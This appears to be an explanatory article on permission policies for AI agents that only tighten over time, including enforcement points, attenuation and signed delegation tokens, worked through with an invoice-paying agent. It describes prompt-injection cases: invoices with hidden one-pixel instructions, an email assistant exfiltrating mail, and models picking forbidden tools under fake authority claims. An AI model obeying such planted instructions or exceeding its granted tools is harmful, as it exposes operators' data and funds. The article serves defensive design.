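# Monotonic permission policies for AI agents: restrictions that only tighten and revocations that are never reversed

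## How an agent's permissions are set and enforced

Under a monotonic permission policy, an AI agent can lose permissions but cannot gain them. The operator (the person or organization that runs the agent) might use one to make sure that an agent that has lost access to a customer database stays locked out for the rest of a job, whatever it reads in the meantime. In mathematics, "monotonic" describes a quantity that moves in only one direction. Writers on access control use the word in more than one sense; here it means that permissions can only be reduced.

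Access control is the part of computer security that governs who may do what to which data. Many of its principles date from the time-sharing machines of the 1960s and 1970s, when people who did not trust one another first had to share a computer. Agents make access control harder because they choose their next action partly based on text that other people wrote.

### The loop, and the place to control it

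An AI agent is a language model joined to a program that carries out some of what the model writes. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), which presents a permission system for agents, describes the loop that most agents share. The user's request goes to the model, and the model produces an action. If the action is a tool call, the program runs it and returns the result, which may be an error message, to the model, which then produces its next action. Otherwise, the task is over and the agent returns its answer. The program also stops the loop after a fixed number of steps.

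A tool is a function with a name and typed arguments, such as one that searches a mailbox by sender and subject. To use a tool, the model writes a short piece of structured text that names it and fills in the arguments. Ordinary software, not the model, then runs the function, and a check can be made before it does. Shi and colleagues place the check there because all of an agent's outside effects pass through tool calls, and because a tool call, unlike the model's free-form reasoning, has a fixed form that a program can test exactly.

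The easier alternative is to write the restrictions into the prompt and trust the model to follow them. Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Claude Haiku 4.5 with 200 tasks, each designed to tempt the model into using a tool outside its role. When the models could see all the tools and had no guidance, they picked a forbidden tool in 48.5% to 68.5% of tasks. Uppala then listed the permitted tools in the prompt and forbade the rest. Llama's rate fell to 4% and Haiku's to 11.5%, but Qwen's fell only to 37%. Claims of authority were especially effective against Haiku. When a task included one, such as an order from a supposed finance chief to override the access controls, Haiku chose a forbidden tool 96% of the time without guidance and 22% with the list.

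In the third condition, a proxy, which is software between the model and its tools, hid the forbidden tools from the model and checked every call again before running it. The rate was zero for all three models, and the proxy's own processing took a median of about 1.5 milliseconds on a test machine.

The percentages for prompting probably make it look worse than it is. None of the three models is a current frontier model, and Uppala forced them to pick a tool every time. In a second run that let the models decline, Haiku called no tool for 99% of the requests that its permitted tools could not satisfy. A strong model that is allowed to decline may therefore get close to zero with instructions alone. But the proxy's rate is zero because of how the proxy works, so it stays zero even if the model is weak or deceived, provided that nobody has tampered with the list of tools or the credentials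 that identify the agent. A prompt cannot give an operator that assurance, and Microsoft's advice on agent identity likewise warns against using prompts in place of hard authorization boundaries.

### The vocabulary of access control

Most of the terms are older than AI agents. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 survey by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and hence as "the unit of accountability". A resource, which the survey calls an "object", is what the principal tries to access, such as a file, a mailbox or a bank account. A permission is one particular form of access, such as reading or writing, and to revoke a permission is to take it away from a principal that had it. Saltzer and Schroeder picture a wall around each resource, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. For an agent, the guard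 is the enforcement point, the component outside the model that allows or blocks each tool call.

An agent may act under its own identity, that of the employee who gave it the task, or a mix of the two, so it is not always clear who the principal is. Microsoft describes investigations that stall because the logs record which tool ran but not under whose authority. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber agencies from five countries recommend making every agent a distinct principal with its own cryptographic keys.

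The guard works from a permission policy, the rules that decide which tool calls, with which arguments, an agent may make. An allow rule names a tool and states conditions on its arguments; a call that meets them may go ahead. A deny rule has the same form and the opposite effect. In Progent, where deny rules go by the name "forbid", the enforcement point handles a call in this order:

1. It collects the rules that name the tool in question.
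2. It tries the deny rules. If one matches, it blocks the call.
3. It tries the allow rules. If one matches, it lets the call through unchanged.
4. If nothing has matched, it blocks the call.

The last step is default deny, which blocks any call that no rule has matched. Deny rules are still useful because they let an operator make exceptions to a broad allow rule. For example, an operator can allow mail to anyone in the company but deny mail to the all-staff list. When Progent blocks a call, it normally sends the agent an error message with the reason so the agent can try another way to finish the task. An operator can also choose to have Progent halt the agent or ask the user.

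Saltzer and Schroeder argue for default deny because its mistakes are easier to notice. If an operator forgets a rule under default deny, the system refuses something it should have permitted, and somebody soon complains. If the system instead permits everything except what a list excludes, a forgotten rule allows something that should have been refused, and ordinary use may never reveal the mistake.

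Least privilege, another principle from the same survey, is the rule that every program and user should work with the smallest set of permissions the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder say it mainly limits the damage from an accident or error. It also makes improper uses of privilege less likely, because fewer privileged programs interact with one another. The six agencies illustrate the danger of ignoring it with a procurement agent that has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, granted at deployment and never reviewed. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, gains all of the agent's permissions, and uses them to alter contracts and approve payments. The audit log looks normal because the actions appear to come from a trusted agent.

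Excess permissions tend to build up gradually. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad read-only role because its first use seems to require only read access. When the agent's work expands to fixing the problems it finds, the team adds more write access than it intended and rarely reviews the permissions again.

Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every resource. For agents, every action with an outside effect must therefore pass through an enforcement point. Saltzer and Schroeder extend the requirement to start-up, recovery and maintenance, and they are wary of any system that saves time by reusing the result of an earlier check, since the underlying authority may have changed. The six agencies describe this failure in a customer-support agent that relies on cached decisions. An attacker who takes over one of its components can use account-management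 functions that should have needed a fresh check each time. All of a permission policy's guarantees depend on complete mediation, which real deployments do not always achieve.

### An invoice agent

For example, a company might use an agent to handle its suppliers' invoices. The agent has four tools: read_mail reads the accounts inbox, read_ledger looks up what the company owes, pay(payee, amount) makes a payment of up to 500, and send_mail(to) sends a message to a given address. The company is the operator, the agent is the principal, and the inbox, the ledger and the bank account are the resources.

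The company keeps a list S of registered suppliers and a list C of contact addresses, which covers those suppliers and its own accounts staff. Its policy P has four allow rules, one per tool, and no deny rules. The allowed set A(P), meaning all the tool calls that P permits, is then:

A(P) = { read_mail, read_ledger } ∪ { pay(payee, amount) : payee in S, 0 < amount ≤ 500 } ∪ { send_mail(to) : to in C }

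The set of permitted calls includes a payment of 320 to a registered supplier. It excludes a payment of 501 to the same supplier and any payment to an unregistered firm. It also excludes deleting the ledger, because no rule covers a tool for that. The rules apply to each call separately, so they don't limit totals, and ten payments of 500 would all be permitted. They restrict who receives a message but not its text.

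### Prompt injection and the shared channel

A language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. Prompt injection exploits this. An attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, hoping the model will act on them. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (Willison, 2026) describes one such attack on an email assistant. When a user asked the assistant to summarize recent mail, an injection in one untrusted message made it submit the contents of dozens of other emails, some of them financial, legal and medical, to the attacker's online form. The assistant sent the data by loading a web address as if it were an image. The company has since fixed the flaw.

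Attackers have begun to target work much like the invoice agent's. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both human readers and AI assistants. Trent (2026) describes in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* a campaign from October 2026 that sent financial controllers fake invoices for around $88,000, with invented reply chains and a discount about to expire. The messages looked like ordinary fraud to human readers, but they also carried an instruction for email agents, hidden in white one-pixel text and invisible characters. The email security company Sublime Security spotted the campaign and published its account on October 26.

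Suppose the invoice agent receives such a message, with hidden instructions to mail the whole ledger to a stranger's address. The agent reads the message with read_mail, treats the instructions as part of its job, looks up the ledger and calls send_mail with the stranger's address. Because that address is not in C, the call is outside A(P), and the enforcement point blocks it regardless of how the hidden instructions affect the model.

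A policy that never changed would stop this attack, but the company sometimes has to change its policy. On the same morning, a real supplier writes that its billing office has moved and asks for payment notices at a new address. This address is not in C either, so the enforcement point blocks the agent's reply, as it blocked the theft. To finish the work, someone or something has to widen the policy by one address, which is also all that the attacker needs. Both requests reach the agent as text in the result of read_mail.

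Shi and colleagues give their own example of the same difficulty. A user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The agent learns only after opening the email that it must also read recent mail and post a summary to Slack, a workplace chat service, so it legitimately needs permissions that nobody could have listed in advance. One of the emails it then reads contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. Freezing the policy at the start would prevent the theft, but it would also prevent the agent from finishing the task. Asking the user to approve every call would in theory preserve both safety and usefulness, but it would remove most of the reason for having an agent. Letting a language model read the incoming text and adjust the rules would bring back the original weakness, because the attacker could address instructions to that model instead.

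A solution can start from the different risks of narrowing and expanding a policy. A change from policy P to policy P′ is a narrowing if A(P′) is contained in A(P), and an expansion if P′ permits any call that P does not. A mistaken narrowing can leave an invoice unpaid, but only a mistaken expansion can give an attacker a call that was previously out of reach. The six agencies' recommendations have the same asymmetry: systems should restrict an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly, and operators should prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges.

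Under the proposed policy, an agent's permissions can shrink automatically in response to anything it reads or does, but they can expand only after explicit approval.

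## What "monotonic" means in access control

In one of its established senses, "monotonic" means nearly the opposite of the rule for agents. The word has a definite meaning only if it is clear what changes and in which direction. Four uses matter for agents:

| Use | What happens | What cannot result |
|---|---|---|
| Protection systems | Time passes | Somebody loses a right |
| Trust management | A client shows more credentials | A granted request becomes a refused one |
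| Composition | Somebody adds a restriction or a tool | A control becomes looser |
| Agent policies over time | Time passes | The agent gains a permitted call |

### Protection systems: rights that only accumulate

The first use comes from the theory of operating systems. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) modeled a computer's permissions as an access matrix, a table with a row for each subject (typically a running program) and a column for each object (typically a file). Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object, such as read, write or own. The matrix changes only through a fixed set of commands. Each command checks whether certain cells contain certain rights and, if they do, carries out a list of simple operations, which can add or delete a right, or create or destroy a subject or object. For example, one command lets a file's owner give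 somebody else the right to read it, and another lets the owner take that right back.

Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, define a monotonic system as one in which nobody can delete rights or destroy subjects and objects. If M_t[s, o] is the set of rights that subject s has over object o at time t, then M_t[s, o] ⊆ M_{t+1}[s, o] for every subject and object. Under an agent policy that only tightens, M_{t+1}[s, o] ⊆ M_t[s, o] instead.

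Researchers studied systems that only accumulate rights because they hoped such systems would be easier to analyze. They wanted to answer what Harrison and colleagues called the safety question: starting from a given matrix, can any sequence of commands enter a right r into a cell that did not contain it before? An owner about to share a file would want to know whether the right could leak to someone untrustworthy.

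Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system. Their proof builds a protection system that simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A chain of subjects represents the machine's tape, rights represent the symbols on the tape and the machine's current state, and commands carry out its moves. The right that represents the final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state, and no algorithm can determine for every machine whether it will.

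A particular system can still be proved safe. Harrison and colleagues also gave an algorithm for deciding safety in systems where each command performs a single operation, although they thought such systems unrealistic. According to Sandhu (1992), in *The Typed Access Matrix Model*, safety remains undecidable for monotonic systems, which ban deletion, even if each command tests at most two cells. Sandhu gave every subject and object a fixed type at creation, which makes safety decidable for a class of monotonic systems that seems to cover most practical policies.

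The safety question is trivial for a policy that only narrows. Such a policy never adds rights, so any call it forbids at the start stays forbidden, and the operator has to inspect only the starting policy.

Sandhu also noted that a model with no deletion at all would be too restrictive for practical use, but that an analyst looking for the worst reachable state can ignore the deletion of a right whenever somebody can undo it by granting the right again. This works because commands in the access matrix model test only for the presence of rights, so an extra right never prevents a command from running. Sandhu considered reversible revocation by far the most common kind.

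Revoking an agent's right does not improve the worst case if an attacker can get the right restored, so it matters who can restore it. Harrison and colleagues suggested leaving trustworthy subjects out of the matrix when asking the safety question, since they could leak rights but presumably won't. By the same reasoning, an attacker cannot get a right restored if only a careful administrator can restore it.

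Ignoring deletions is not always valid, and Tripunitara and Li found that a proof in the 1976 paper does so where it is invalid. Under the 1976 definition, a right leaks if it enters a cell that lacked it immediately beforehand, so deleting a right and putting it back counts as a leak. Tripunitara and Li prefer to count a leak only if the cell lacked the right at the start, which they find more intuitive and closer to what was probably meant in 1976. For revocation, however, the 1976 definition is probably more useful, because an operator who has cut off an agent's access to a database wants to know whether that access can return, even though the agent had it at the start.

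### Trust management: credentials that can only help

Trust management is a form of access control for settings with no central authority. It lets one party delegate some of its access decisions to others. A client sends a request with credentials, which are signed statements such as "this key belongs to an employee of a registered supplier". The site receiving the request checks whether its policy and the credentials together justify it. PolicyMaker was an early system of this kind. Blaze, Feigenbaum and Strauss, in *Compliance Checking in the PolicyMaker Trust Management System*, describe its central question as whether the key that signed a request has the authority to take the requested action.

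In trust management, "monotonic" means that adding credentials never turns a grant into a refusal. If a site grants a request based on a set of credentials D, it also grants the request based on any larger set E with D ⊆ E. A missing credential can therefore cause a refusal but never a grant. RT, a family of policy languages presented in *Design of a Role-based Trust-management Framework* (Li, Mitchell and Winsborough, 2002), has this property in its standard form. Safety is also easier to analyze in RT than in the access matrix. In *Beyond Proof-of-compliance*, Li, Mitchell and Winsborough showed that most of the safety questions they studied can be answered in polynomial time.

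Monotonicity is useful because a site cannot detect credentials that a client withholds. If a policy refused anyone who presented a "suspended" credential, suspended clients would leave it out. Dung and Thang therefore divide a site's policy into imported policies, which should always be monotonic, and locally designed ones, which need not be. A site can look up its own records, so a client cannot hide them.

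Monotonic policies of this kind cannot express some ordinary business rules. *Privacy-Preserving Credential Verification for Non-monotonic Trust Management Systems* gives separation of duties as an example. A company might want to prevent the employee who registers a supplier from also approving payments to it. Under this rule, evidence that someone registered the supplier removes their permission to approve those payments, which a monotonic policy does not allow.

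Revocation has the same effect, because a revocation notice is new information that removes a permission. If a notice goes missing, a system that relies on it can grant a request by mistake. *Nonmonotonicity in Trust Management* proposes a partial remedy: requiring sufficiently fresh credentials, which makes the system "temporarily monotonic". The two uses of "monotonic" conflict because permanent revocation is typical of a monotonic agent policy but makes a trust-management system non-monotonic.

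### Composition: restrictions that only add up

A composed policy combines several smaller ones. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) presents one for agents that use many tools in a session. A file reader and a web client may each pass their own security check, yet an agent with both can send an internal document to an outside server.

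Each tool in the system has a policy that states how sensitive its data is, whether the data may leave the organization, which network zones the tool may run in, how long a session may last, and how strictly various security controls apply. For a chain of tools, the system takes the highest sensitivity, the strictest setting of each control, the shortest session and only the zones that every tool permits. If any tool prohibits sending data outside the organization, the prohibition covers the whole chain. Adding a tool can therefore tighten these restrictions but can never loosen them. The system has to check the whole chain rather than pairs of tools, because three tools limited to zones {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, C} have a zone in common in each pair but none across all three.

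When an agent receives another tool and the system accepts the longer chain, the agent can make calls that were previously unavailable. Adding the tool therefore expands the allowed set, even if every control on the session is at least as strict as before.

Schneider and colleagues tested every combination in a catalog of 32 tools governed by 16 policies. In its default mode, their system blocked 79.2% of policy pairs and 95.5% of triples. A second mode, which lets tools handle data above their sensitivity level but keeps that data inside the organization, blocked 42.5% of pairs and 60.5% of triples. These rates depend heavily on how the catalog spreads its policies across sensitivity levels, so another organization's rates might be much lower. In both modes, the email policy was incompatible with every other policy, so an invoice agent that needs to look up a ledger and send mail could not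 have started work with these tools.

Composition can also combine the policies of two parties. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) let the owner of a data source set the most that any agent may do with it. A second policy, specific to each agent, can only reduce that maximum, by adding conditions, lowering limits or shortening lists. They prove that the owner's policy alone already permits everything that the two policies permit together.

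The proof does not cover adding another allow rule to the owner's policy, which is an ordinary expansion. It also does not cover partial masking of text, because it may be impossible to say which of two masks is stricter. For example, one mask might show the first four digits of an account number and another the last four.

In tests with simulated business software, the system cut the rate at which protected data leaked or a forbidden action went through from 57.6% to 0.2%. The share of requests that agents fulfilled also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%. These figures cover the whole system, including its redaction of the data that agents receive, so they are weak evidence of how much the composition rule contributes by itself.

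### Narrowing over time, and the weaker promise of a ceiling

For an agent's policy, what matters is how the allowed set changes as time passes. If the agent starts under policy P0 and later operates under P1, P2 and so on, the policy is monotonic when

A(P0) ⊇ A(P1) ⊇ A(P2) ⊇ …

Under a monotonic policy, a call that leaves the allowed set never returns to it. Progent can enforce such a policy on an agent while a task runs. Attenuation applies the same restriction from one holder of authority to the next, rather than over time, so each holder's allowed set is contained in the previous holder's.

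A ceiling is a weaker guarantee than monotonicity. It fixes a policy K in advance and requires A(Pt) ⊆ A(K) at every time t, but the agent's permissions can grow or shrink within that limit. The owner's policy in the system of Millstone and colleagues is a ceiling. Their guarantee applies to each call separately, and it extends to a whole run only while the policies and the other inputs to each decision stay fixed. If somebody loosens the agent's own policy between two calls, the agent regains permissions without exceeding the ceiling.

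Suppose the invoice agent reads a suspicious email, and the company's software responds by cutting the agent's payment limit from 500 to 50. If the policy only set a ceiling of 500, the software could raise the limit back to 500 an hour later, and an attacker who triggered that change could get payments of up to 500. Under a monotonic policy, the limit would stay at 50 or below.

A monotonic policy can never allow more than it did at the start, so its initial permissions act as a ceiling. A ceiling alone does not make a policy monotonic, because an operator can still remove permissions below it and later restore them. This makes ceilings much easier to manage, since the operator can correct a mistaken restriction, but they are a poor defense when an attacker wants something the agent was allowed to do an hour ago.

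### Why counting rules misleads

Looking at the rules themselves is an unreliable way to check for narrowing, for several reasons. A policy can have fewer rules than before, or allow rules that each cover less, without reducing what the agent can do.

Deny rules are the simplest case. In Millstone and colleagues' system, as in Progent, they override allow rules, so the policy allows only calls that match an allow rule and no deny rule. Adding a deny rule can therefore only narrow what the agent may do, even though it makes the policy longer. Deleting the exception for the all-staff mailing list, for example, would shorten the policy but let the agent write to all staff.

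Limits on how often an agent may do something cause a subtler problem. *Agenra*, a language for agent permissions (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026), gives the example of a task that may delete two items, A and B, once each. The policy contains two single-use grants: grant 1 covers deleting B, and grant 2 covers deleting A. For each call, the system checks the grants in order and uses up the first available match.

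If the agent deletes A and then B, the system skips grant 1 and uses grant 2 for A, then uses grant 1 for B, and both deletions succeed. Now suppose somebody widens grant 1 to cover either item. Deleting A uses up grant 1 and leaves only grant 2, which doesn't cover B. The second deletion fails, although the policy appears more generous than before. The agent can also now delete A twice, using a different grant each time, which the task was never supposed to allow.

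| Attempted deletions | Grant 1 covers B only | Grant 1 covers A or B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | Both succeed | B fails |
| B, then A | Both succeed | Both succeed |
| A, then A | The second fails | Both succeed |

The reverse of this example is more worrying for a monotonic policy. Suppose the company starts with the wider grant 1 and later tightens it to cover only B. No grant covers more than it did before, yet the agent can now delete A and then B, which the old policy blocked. A program that checked each rule separately for narrowing would approve this change.

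A cleverer way of assigning grants would not fully solve the problem. Shivakumar and colleagues adapt an earlier result about digital-rights licenses to show why. If an agent has two single-use grants, one for A or B and the other for A or C, and first calls A, the system must use up one of them. If it uses the grant for A or B, a later call to B will fail, and if it uses the grant for A or C, a later call to C will fail. No fixed rule can get both cases right unless the system knows what the agent will do next, or can delay choosing a grant or change the choice later.

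When permissions run out with use, comparing two policies requires comparing the whole sequences of calls they allow. Let Seq(P) be the set of call sequences that policy P allows from a fresh start. A change from P to P′ is a narrowing if Seq(P′) ⊆ Seq(P). The invoice agent's rules treat each call separately, so comparing A(P) with A(P′) is enough.

Agenra checks for the opposite containment because it is designed to keep policy changes from breaking legitimate work. Its designers wrote 51 policy changes as tests, and the checks certified all 21 that preserved every workflow and none of the 30 that broke one. A change that preserves every workflow can still be unsafe. In another test, raising a limit on sending a report preserved every workflow but also let the agent send the report a second time. An operator who wants to prevent changes from expanding an agent's permissions therefore can't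 rely on these checks.

### Policies that cannot be ranked

Some pairs of policies have no order at all. Starting from the invoice agent's policy P, which allows payments of up to 500 to any registered supplier, the company might consider two replacements that differ from P only in their payment rules:

- Q allows payments of up to 100 to any registered supplier.
- R allows payments of up to 500, but only to one supplier, Alder.

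Q and R both narrow P. But Q permits a payment of 80 to a supplier other than Alder, which R forbids, and R permits a payment of 400 to Alder, which Q forbids. Neither allowed set contains the other, so Q and R are incomparable.

If the company moves from Q to R, the agent loses many possible payments but gains a few, so the change counts as an expansion no matter how much the agent loses. An attacker may need only the one payment of 400. Without fresh approval, the company can move from Q toward R only as far as the overlap of the two, which is payments of up to 100 to Alder.

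The supplier with the new billing office presents the same problem. Replacing its old address with the new one lets the agent write to an address it could not write to before, so the swap is an expansion and needs approval, even though the contact list stays the same length and the change may seem routine.

### How long "never" lasts

A promise that a permission will never return also has a scope, which can be much shorter than it sounds.

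In *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, Marín and Chaudhary (2026) describe a governance system whose interventions can only restrict an agent. They call this monotonic restriction, but they analyze it only within a single evaluation, where no later check can relax the result of an earlier one. By itself, this does not prevent the next evaluation from permitting what the last one refused. Their design also includes a controller that can tighten the system's alarm thresholds between evaluations but cannot loosen them. Once the thresholds are as strict as they can be, the only stronger response is to shut the agent down.

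Some monotonic restrictions last only for one task or session. In Schneider and colleagues' system, a session's sensitivity level can rise but not fall until the session ends. Agenra "permanently" stops using an address if the directory returns conflicting answers for it, but only for the current task. If the invoice agent lost send_mail under a rule like this, it would regain the tool when it started on the next day's invoices.

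If a monotonic policy applies only to individual credentials, a revoked credential stays revoked forever, but the operator can issue a new one, with its own identifier and exactly the same permissions, without violating the policy. The agent can then do everything it could do before the revocation.

If a revocation lasts for **the life of the system**, nobody can restore the permission by any route, including a new grant, without replacing the system. In the access matrix, no command could enter the right again. Sandhu thought a model was too restrictive for practical use if it could never delete a right, and the same objection could be made to a system that can never restore one. If the company's software took send_mail away by mistake, the company would have to build another invoice agent to get the permission back.

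## Attenuation: passing on less authority than one holds

Attenuation narrows authority as it passes from one holder to the next. Suppose the invoice agent delegates small bills to a second agent, which delegates those from the supplier Alder to a third. Neither needs to be able to pay 500 to any registered supplier. If the invoice agent shares its own credentials with them, an instruction hidden in an email from Alder can trigger any payment the invoice agent could make.

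Popular toolkits for building agents leave attenuation to the developer. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) looked at the default settings of LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen and found nothing that would confine a hijacked helper agent to its own task. They ran an attack only on LangGraph and inspected the code of the other two. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells security software for agents, so they have an interest in finding gaps, but they cite independent researchers who reached a similar conclusion about an overlapping set of toolkits.

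### From object capabilities to signed tokens

Attenuation comes from research on capabilities, which Dennis and Van Horn introduced in 1966. A capability is an unforgeable token that identifies a resource and carries permission to use it. In *Access Control for Agentic AI*, Wei and Xiong (2026) credit this research with treating authority as something one can hold, narrow and pass on, but they note that narrowing a capability has always been harder than passing it on.

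Capabilities were an answer to the confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a program into using its own authority on their behalf. The invoice agent is a confused deputy if it uses the company's standing permission to pay a payee named in a stranger's email. A capability system would prevent this by requiring whoever requests a payment to supply the authority for it, which the stranger doesn't have.

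In an object-capability program, a capability is a reference to an object, and code can use only the objects it has references to. To attenuate its payment capability, the invoice agent's program would create a wrapper object that forwards a payment request to the real payment object only if the amount is at most 100. The helper receives a reference to the wrapper and has no way to reach the payment object directly.

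This works well inside one program. Between machines, the wrapper becomes a server that has to stay online and relay every request. The holder could instead ask the payment service for a narrower credential, but it would have to do so for every delegation. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) presents a third way, in which the holder makes the narrower credential without contacting anyone.

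### A macaroon, step by step

A macaroon is a token made of an identifier, a list of restrictions called caveats, and one keyed digest. A keyed digest, here an HMAC, is a short string computed from a secret key and a message. Only someone with the key can feasibly compute the digest for a new message, and the digest doesn't reveal the key.

In the invoice example, the payment service creates a random root key K, which it never shares, and a public identifier, id, that lets it find K again. It then computes the first digest and adds a caveat for the invoice agent's limit:

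s0 = HMAC(K, id)

s1 = HMAC(s0, "amount ≤ 500")

The second line uses the previous digest as its key. The service gives the invoice agent the identifier, the caveat and s1, but keeps s0 to itself. When the invoice agent delegates small bills, it adds a caveat in the same way, with s1 as the key, and the second agent does the same for Alder's invoices:

s2 = HMAC(s1, "amount ≤ 100")

s3 = HMAC(s2, "payee = Alder")

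Each recipient gets the full list of caveats so far but only the latest digest.

| Holder | Caveats in the token | Digest in the token | Payments it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent | amount ≤ 500 | s1 | Up to 500 to any registered supplier |
| Small-bills agent | amount ≤ 500, amount ≤ 100 | s2 | Up to 100 to any registered supplier |
| Alder agent | amount ≤ 500, amount ≤ 100, payee = Alder | s3 | Up to 100 to Alder |

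When the Alder agent asks to pay Alder 80, it sends its token along with the request. The payment service then verifies the token:

1. It uses the identifier to find the root key K.
2. It recomputes s0, s1, s2 and s3 from K, the identifier and the listed caveats.
3. It compares its own s3 with the digest in the token and refuses the request if they differ.
4. It checks every caveat against the request and refuses if any of them is false.

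The payment of 80 meets all three caveats, so it goes through. A payment of 80 to another supplier, Birch, would pass the first three steps and fail the fourth.

Suppose an injected instruction causes the Alder agent to delete "payee = Alder" from its token. The service would then recompute the chain only as far as s2, so the agent would have to present s2 as its digest, but it has only s3. Getting s2 from s3 would require recovering an HMAC key from the output, and computing s2 afresh would require s1, which the agent never received. Changing "amount ≤ 100" to "amount ≤ 1000" also fails, because it alters every later digest and the agent can't compute the new ones without s1.

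Adding a caveat is easy because s3 is the key for the next step. The Alder agent can compute HMAC(s3, "time < 17:00") and pass on a token that stops working at five o'clock. Adding "amount ≤ 1000" would not raise the limit, because the service requires every caveat to hold and the limit of 100 is still on the list. Birgisson and colleagues trace the security of the chain to the standard assumptions about HMAC, and cite full proofs by Adriana López-Alt for three versions of the construction.

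A caveat can also require a fresh statement from a third party. The invoice agent might allow a payment only if the accounts department's server confirms that a person has approved the bill. To add this caveat, the agent picks a new key and puts two encrypted copies of it in the token. The accounts server can decrypt one copy, along with the condition to check, and the payment service can decrypt the other when it recomputes the chain. If the condition holds, the accounts server uses the new key to issue a second macaroon. The helper then presents both macaroons to the payment service, which needs no prior relationship with the accounts server.

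Macaroons have two weaknesses that matter for agents. Anyone who obtains a copy of a macaroon can use it, unless a caveat ties it to a particular machine or user. Verifying a macaroon also requires the root key, and anyone with the root key can create a token with no caveats. That is fine when the payment service checks its own tokens, but a company would not want to give the same key to every outside service its agents use.

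### Tokens that any service can check

Public-key signatures avoid sharing the root key. The issuer signs with a private key, and any service can verify the signature with the matching public key, which cannot be used to make new tokens.

Biscuit is a token format of this kind. According to the documentation for its Haskell library, a token starts with a block of facts and rules signed by its creator, and any later blocks can only restrict the token further. A holder can add a block offline, but according to Biscuit's Rust documentation, changing or removing one makes the signature check fail. A holder can also seal a token so that nobody can add more blocks.

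Biscuit's designers also changed how people write restrictions. A macaroon's caveat is a string of bytes, and each service has to invent its own way to encode and test it. According to Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021), developers found this hard to use, so Biscuit uses a Datalog-based logic language that can express roles and hierarchies as well as simple limits. The Eclipse Foundation now hosts the project.

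*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes a token format specifically for agents. It builds on OAuth, the common standard for giving an application limited access to an account. A root issuer signs the first token, which lists the permitted tools and arguments and contains the public key of the agent that will hold it. To delegate, that agent writes a child token containing the recipient's public key and a digest of the parent token, then signs it with its own private key. The last agent presents the whole chain to the enforcement point and signs each call, including the tool's name and arguments. The enforcement point can check all of this offline with only the root issuer's public key.

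A child token has to obey these rules:

| Dimension | Rule | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The parent must already have every tool in the child | A token for pay alone cannot produce one for send_mail |
| Arguments | Each constraint must be at least as strict as the parent's | A limit of 500 can become 100, but 100 cannot become 500 |
| Depth | Each step adds exactly one, up to a maximum that later holders can lower but not raise | With a maximum of 2, the Alder agent cannot delegate further |
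| Lifetime | The child must expire no later than its parent | A token that expires at 17:00 cannot produce one that lasts until 18:00 |

Once a token constrains any argument of a tool, every call to that tool must supply exactly the arguments that the token lists. If the parent token lists payee and amount, a child token that adds a memo or drops the amount would permit calls that the parent forbids, so the enforcement point rejects the child. The child can choose which arguments to list only if the parent places no constraints on the tool.

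Attenuation in this format is also riskier to check than in a macaroon. A macaroon keeps every caveat from every earlier holder, and the service tests them all, so it never has to compare one token with another. In Niyikiza's design, each child token has its own full list of permissions, and the enforcement point tests the call only against the last token. It must therefore also check that each child is no broader than its parent, and a mistake in that check could expand an agent's authority.

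Niyikiza handles this by allowing only comparisons that have an explicit rule. For example, a parent that permits any amount up to 500 can have a child that permits exactly 50, but not a child that permits only 50 and 100. The second child is also narrower than the parent, but the draft has no rule for comparing a list with a range. An enforcement point also refuses any type of constraint it doesn't recognize. These refusals will sometimes block legitimate delegation, but that is safer than granting too much authority. Niyikiza calls the comparison rules novel and is still verifying them formally. An automated search found no counterexample with up to eight constraints and eight values, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that the rules hold for tokens of any size.

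Niyikiza's proposal is far from being a standard. It is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, and no IETF group has adopted it. The first version dates from March 2026, and the second, dated June 15, expires on December 17, 2026. Another Internet-Draft, *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), takes a similar approach, and its designers intend the two to converge.

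### Why a chain of delegations cannot add authority

If each token is no broader than its parent, the last one should be no broader than the first. *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) has a simple version of this rule. Its tokens specify an action a, a resource r, a budget of calls b, an expiry time e and the number of further delegations allowed, d. A child token, marked with primes, is a valid attenuation of its parent when

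a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e and d′ < d

If the rule holds from parent to child and from child to grandchild, it also holds from parent to grandchild. Since d falls at every step, every chain must end. To check a delegated token, AgentCap works back from the last link to the root, verifying each signature, comparing each token with its parent, and checking that nobody has revoked any link.

AgentCap's order is stricter than the invoice agent needs, because a child must keep exactly the same action and resource. An agent that may write to a whole folder, for example, could not pass on access to a single file in it. The order is also too coarse, because it contains nothing about arguments and so cannot express a limit of 100 or a single payee. AgentCap can restrict payees in another way, by checking whether the payee's name came from a trusted source, but it does this when it first issues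 a token for a call.

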